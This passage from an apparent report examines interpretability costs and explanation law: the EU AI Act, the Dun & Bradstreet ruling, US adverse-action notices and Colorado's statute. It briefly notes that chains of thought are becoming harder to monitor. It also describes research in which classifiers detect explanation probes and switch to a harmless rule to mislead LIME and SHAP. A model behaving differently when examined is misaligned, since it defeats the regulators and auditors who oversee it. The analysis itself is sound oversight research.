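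Ordinary models may become easier to interpret without any spending on interpretability. Cammarata argues that improvements intended to help deep networks learn have already made them easier to interpret. The sparse neuron circuits that Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* may also let developers skip training a dictionary. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many single weights in sparse models but not in ordinary ones. The decline in readable chains of thought suggests that standard models could also become harder to monitor. If the cost of retrofitting rose to 10 per version, the break-even point would fall to two versions.

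Waiting is less risky for a company that trains a new base model every year, because it can reconsider the decision with each model. Meanwhile, it can study interpretable designs at small scale. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of sparse models, up to the capability of GPT-3, to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in larger models. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on one important type of behaviour, such as deception, which would take less computing than explaining all of a model's behaviour.

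### Costs that nobody has measured

Companies rarely publish what they spend on labelling features, repairing tools or checking them after an update, so there is little basis for choosing a realistic r. The cost of preparing a concept library is also unclear. Guide Labs reports that its main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, but that figure excludes the separate job of labelling a trillion tokens. Most of the transfer studies measured accuracy or reconstruction, not the staff time that reuse saved.

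For a fair comparison, developers would train two models of at least Steerling's size on the same data, one with a concept layer and one without. They would then fine-tune both several times, give the same auditors a fixed budget to find planted faults in each version, and record every hour of work and computing.

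## Do laws and customers demand explanations?

A company may have to pay for interpretability, whatever it costs, if a law or a customer requires an explanation. A rule can require *reasons* for a decision about one person, such as why a bank refused a loan. It can require *instructions* that help a bank or hospital use a system properly and recognise when not to trust it. Or it can require an account of the model's internal *mechanism*, which researchers try to provide through circuit analysis. Existing laws mostly require reasons and instructions, and companies can often supply both without examining the model's activations.

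### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, a supplier must make its system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output, and must provide instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The article does not specify an explanation method or require the supplier to disclose the model's internal steps.

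Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person significantly harmed by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The wording leaves open how much a bank, for example, must reveal about how its system arrived at a score.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and that these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 13 is in one of those sections. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk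 systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closest to requiring an explanation of how a model works. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the EU's AI Office can now request information from developers of these models and run evaluations. These powers let officials examine a model but don't require its developer to understand it.

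### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

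An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the woman should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the company's explanation.

The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", however complex the calculation. But the court held that neither a formula nor a description of every step would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. Telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

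The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, at least for how a company used someone's data, so an explanation that merely sounds right is not enough. A circuit diagram would probably not be enough either, for the same reason as the formula. But the ruling sets no technical test of faithfulness, and an individual may need a regulator or court to check the company's account.

The right can also apply when one company produces a score and another uses it to make a decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the Court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, under which a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other business "draws strongly" on it.

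### Notices of refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal or tell them they have a right to receive those reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

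In 2022, the CFPB applied this duty to complex algorithms in Circular 2022-03. The CFPB said lenders could not use a model so opaque that they could not give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to validate them. This came close to requiring evidence of faithfulness. But the CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the proper use of sample refusal forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

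The duty to give accurate reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three principal changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns these notices. A lender whose explanation tool gives false reasons can still break the law, but there is no longer federal guidance to validate the tool.

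In April 2026, bank supervisors also replaced the framework used since 2011 for how banks should check their own models and rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

Colorado has gone further than federal law in some ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the state's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company that uses an automated system in refusing someone a loan must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can ask for the categories and sources of the personal data used, and for a human review where commercially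 reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, but does not need its weights or source code.

The system's developer must give the lender instructions, including known limitations and guidance on human review. A federal credit notice can satisfy the Colorado notice rules if it contains everything they require. Regulators have since extended the law to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

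### One refused loan

Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and requires a total of 100, and an applicant scores 70. The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons for refusal. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
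|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 4 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 27 | 12 | 29 | 14 |
| Payment record | 10 | 19 | 9 | 21 | 11 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 30 | 5 | 32 | 7 |
| Total | 70 | 100 | 30 | 120 | 50 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison produces "length of credit history" and "payment record". The second produces "income" and "length of credit history". Income matters least in the first comparison and most in the second. Both calculations are correct, and SHAP would give the same shortfalls if it used the same comparison groups.

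Two attribution methods can produce different reasons for the same neural network's decision, even with the same comparison group. Suppose a network scores applicants by the lower of two ratings, income and credit history. An applicant rated 1 for income and 2 for credit history scores 3 points lower than a typical successful applicant, who is rated 4 for both. Integrated gradients attribute all 3 points to income, while Shapley values attribute 2 to income and 1 to credit history. The notice might list one reason or two, depending on which method the lender's software uses.

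The Court of Justice's suggestion gives a different answer. Suppose income can earn up to 60 points in the points system, and each other factor up to 35. Raising income to 50 points would have secured the loan, but a perfect score on any one of the other factors would not. The first comparison ranked income last, although it was the only factor that could have changed the decision by itself. This does not make the comparison's reasons false, but they are poor advice for someone who wants to apply again.

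### Explanations from an interested party

A lender that wants to avoid awkward questions about income could choose the comparison that leaves income out. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a decision may have several defensible explanations, and that the company chooses which one to give while the recipient cannot see the others. The explanation is therefore weak evidence that the decision was fair, even if every number in it is correct.

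A company can also design a model to mislead the explanation method. LIME and SHAP both explain a model by testing it on artificially altered inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when they detected altered inputs. The explanations then pointed to the harmless rule.

A company's explanations can still be useful despite these results. For example, a regulator can test the claim "You would have received the loan with an income score of 50" by running the model on the application with that score. The regulator would need to be sure that it was testing the model the lender used. It would also have to choose some of the tests itself, because a lender can pick a true counterfactual that suits it as easily as it can pick a convenient attribution.

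### What organisations do in practice

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020) reports interviews with about 50 people at some 30 organisations. Most of the explanations in use helped the organisations' own engineers debug models, and few reached the people affected by a decision. Goodfire describes a similar market today.

Later surveys suggest that explanation tools have become common in finance without giving firms a full understanding of their systems. In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of firms using AI said they used some explanation method. Feature importance scores and Shapley values were the most common. Yet 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The survey links the lack of understanding to models bought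 from other companies.

Hospitals also depend on suppliers for their models. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 79% used models from the supplier of their electronic records, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. The survey did not measure demand for explanations, but many hospitals had not done even these simpler checks. They could benefit more from clear instructions and test results than from an account of the model's circuits.

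Evidence from 2026 is thinner. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks often let AI score borrowers without updating their own rules, but this is a trade-press account rather than a survey. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that European banks welcomed the delay to the AI Act. Banks would receive instructions under Article 13 but would also have duties of their own, so their reaction suggests that they expect the burdens of the rules to outweigh the benefits, at least in the short term.

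### Do the rules reward faithful methods?

Both EU and US law require a company to describe what it actually did, so an unfaithful explanation carries some legal risk. That risk creates demand for better methods only if someone is likely to discover the error. A refused applicant sees a few reasons and cannot test them against the model. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules. A lender therefore has a much stronger reason to buy software that produces consistent, readable notices than to pay for proof that the notices are faithful.

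The rules may do more to encourage simple models than explanation methods. A lender that uses a points system can calculate each factor's contribution exactly, so it has no approximation to validate. Rudin recommends simple models for high-stakes decisions, but using them creates little demand for methods that explain large neural networks.

One reason regulators have given for not requiring more is that extra detail may not help the person who receives it. The Court of Justice rejected formulas on this ground, and the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to be useful. This is a good argument for short notices, but not against giving regulators fuller evidence. Companies' trade secrets are not a complete objection either, since the Court's ruling lets a regulator or court see information that the applicant cannot.

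Cost is another reason. The CFPB withdrew its guidance to reduce compliance burdens, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push* (2025), and the EU's amending law is also meant to lighten the burden on companies.

Regulators also say that the groundwork for rules is missing. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that US bank supervisors left generative AI out of their guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The missing groundwork is the strongest reason not to require explanations of a model's internal mechanism, since researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness on which a law could set a minimum score. It is a weaker reason not to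 check the grounds a lender gives for refusing an application, because a regulator could take a sample of refusals, change the factors named in each notice, and run the lender's model again to see whether the decision changes.
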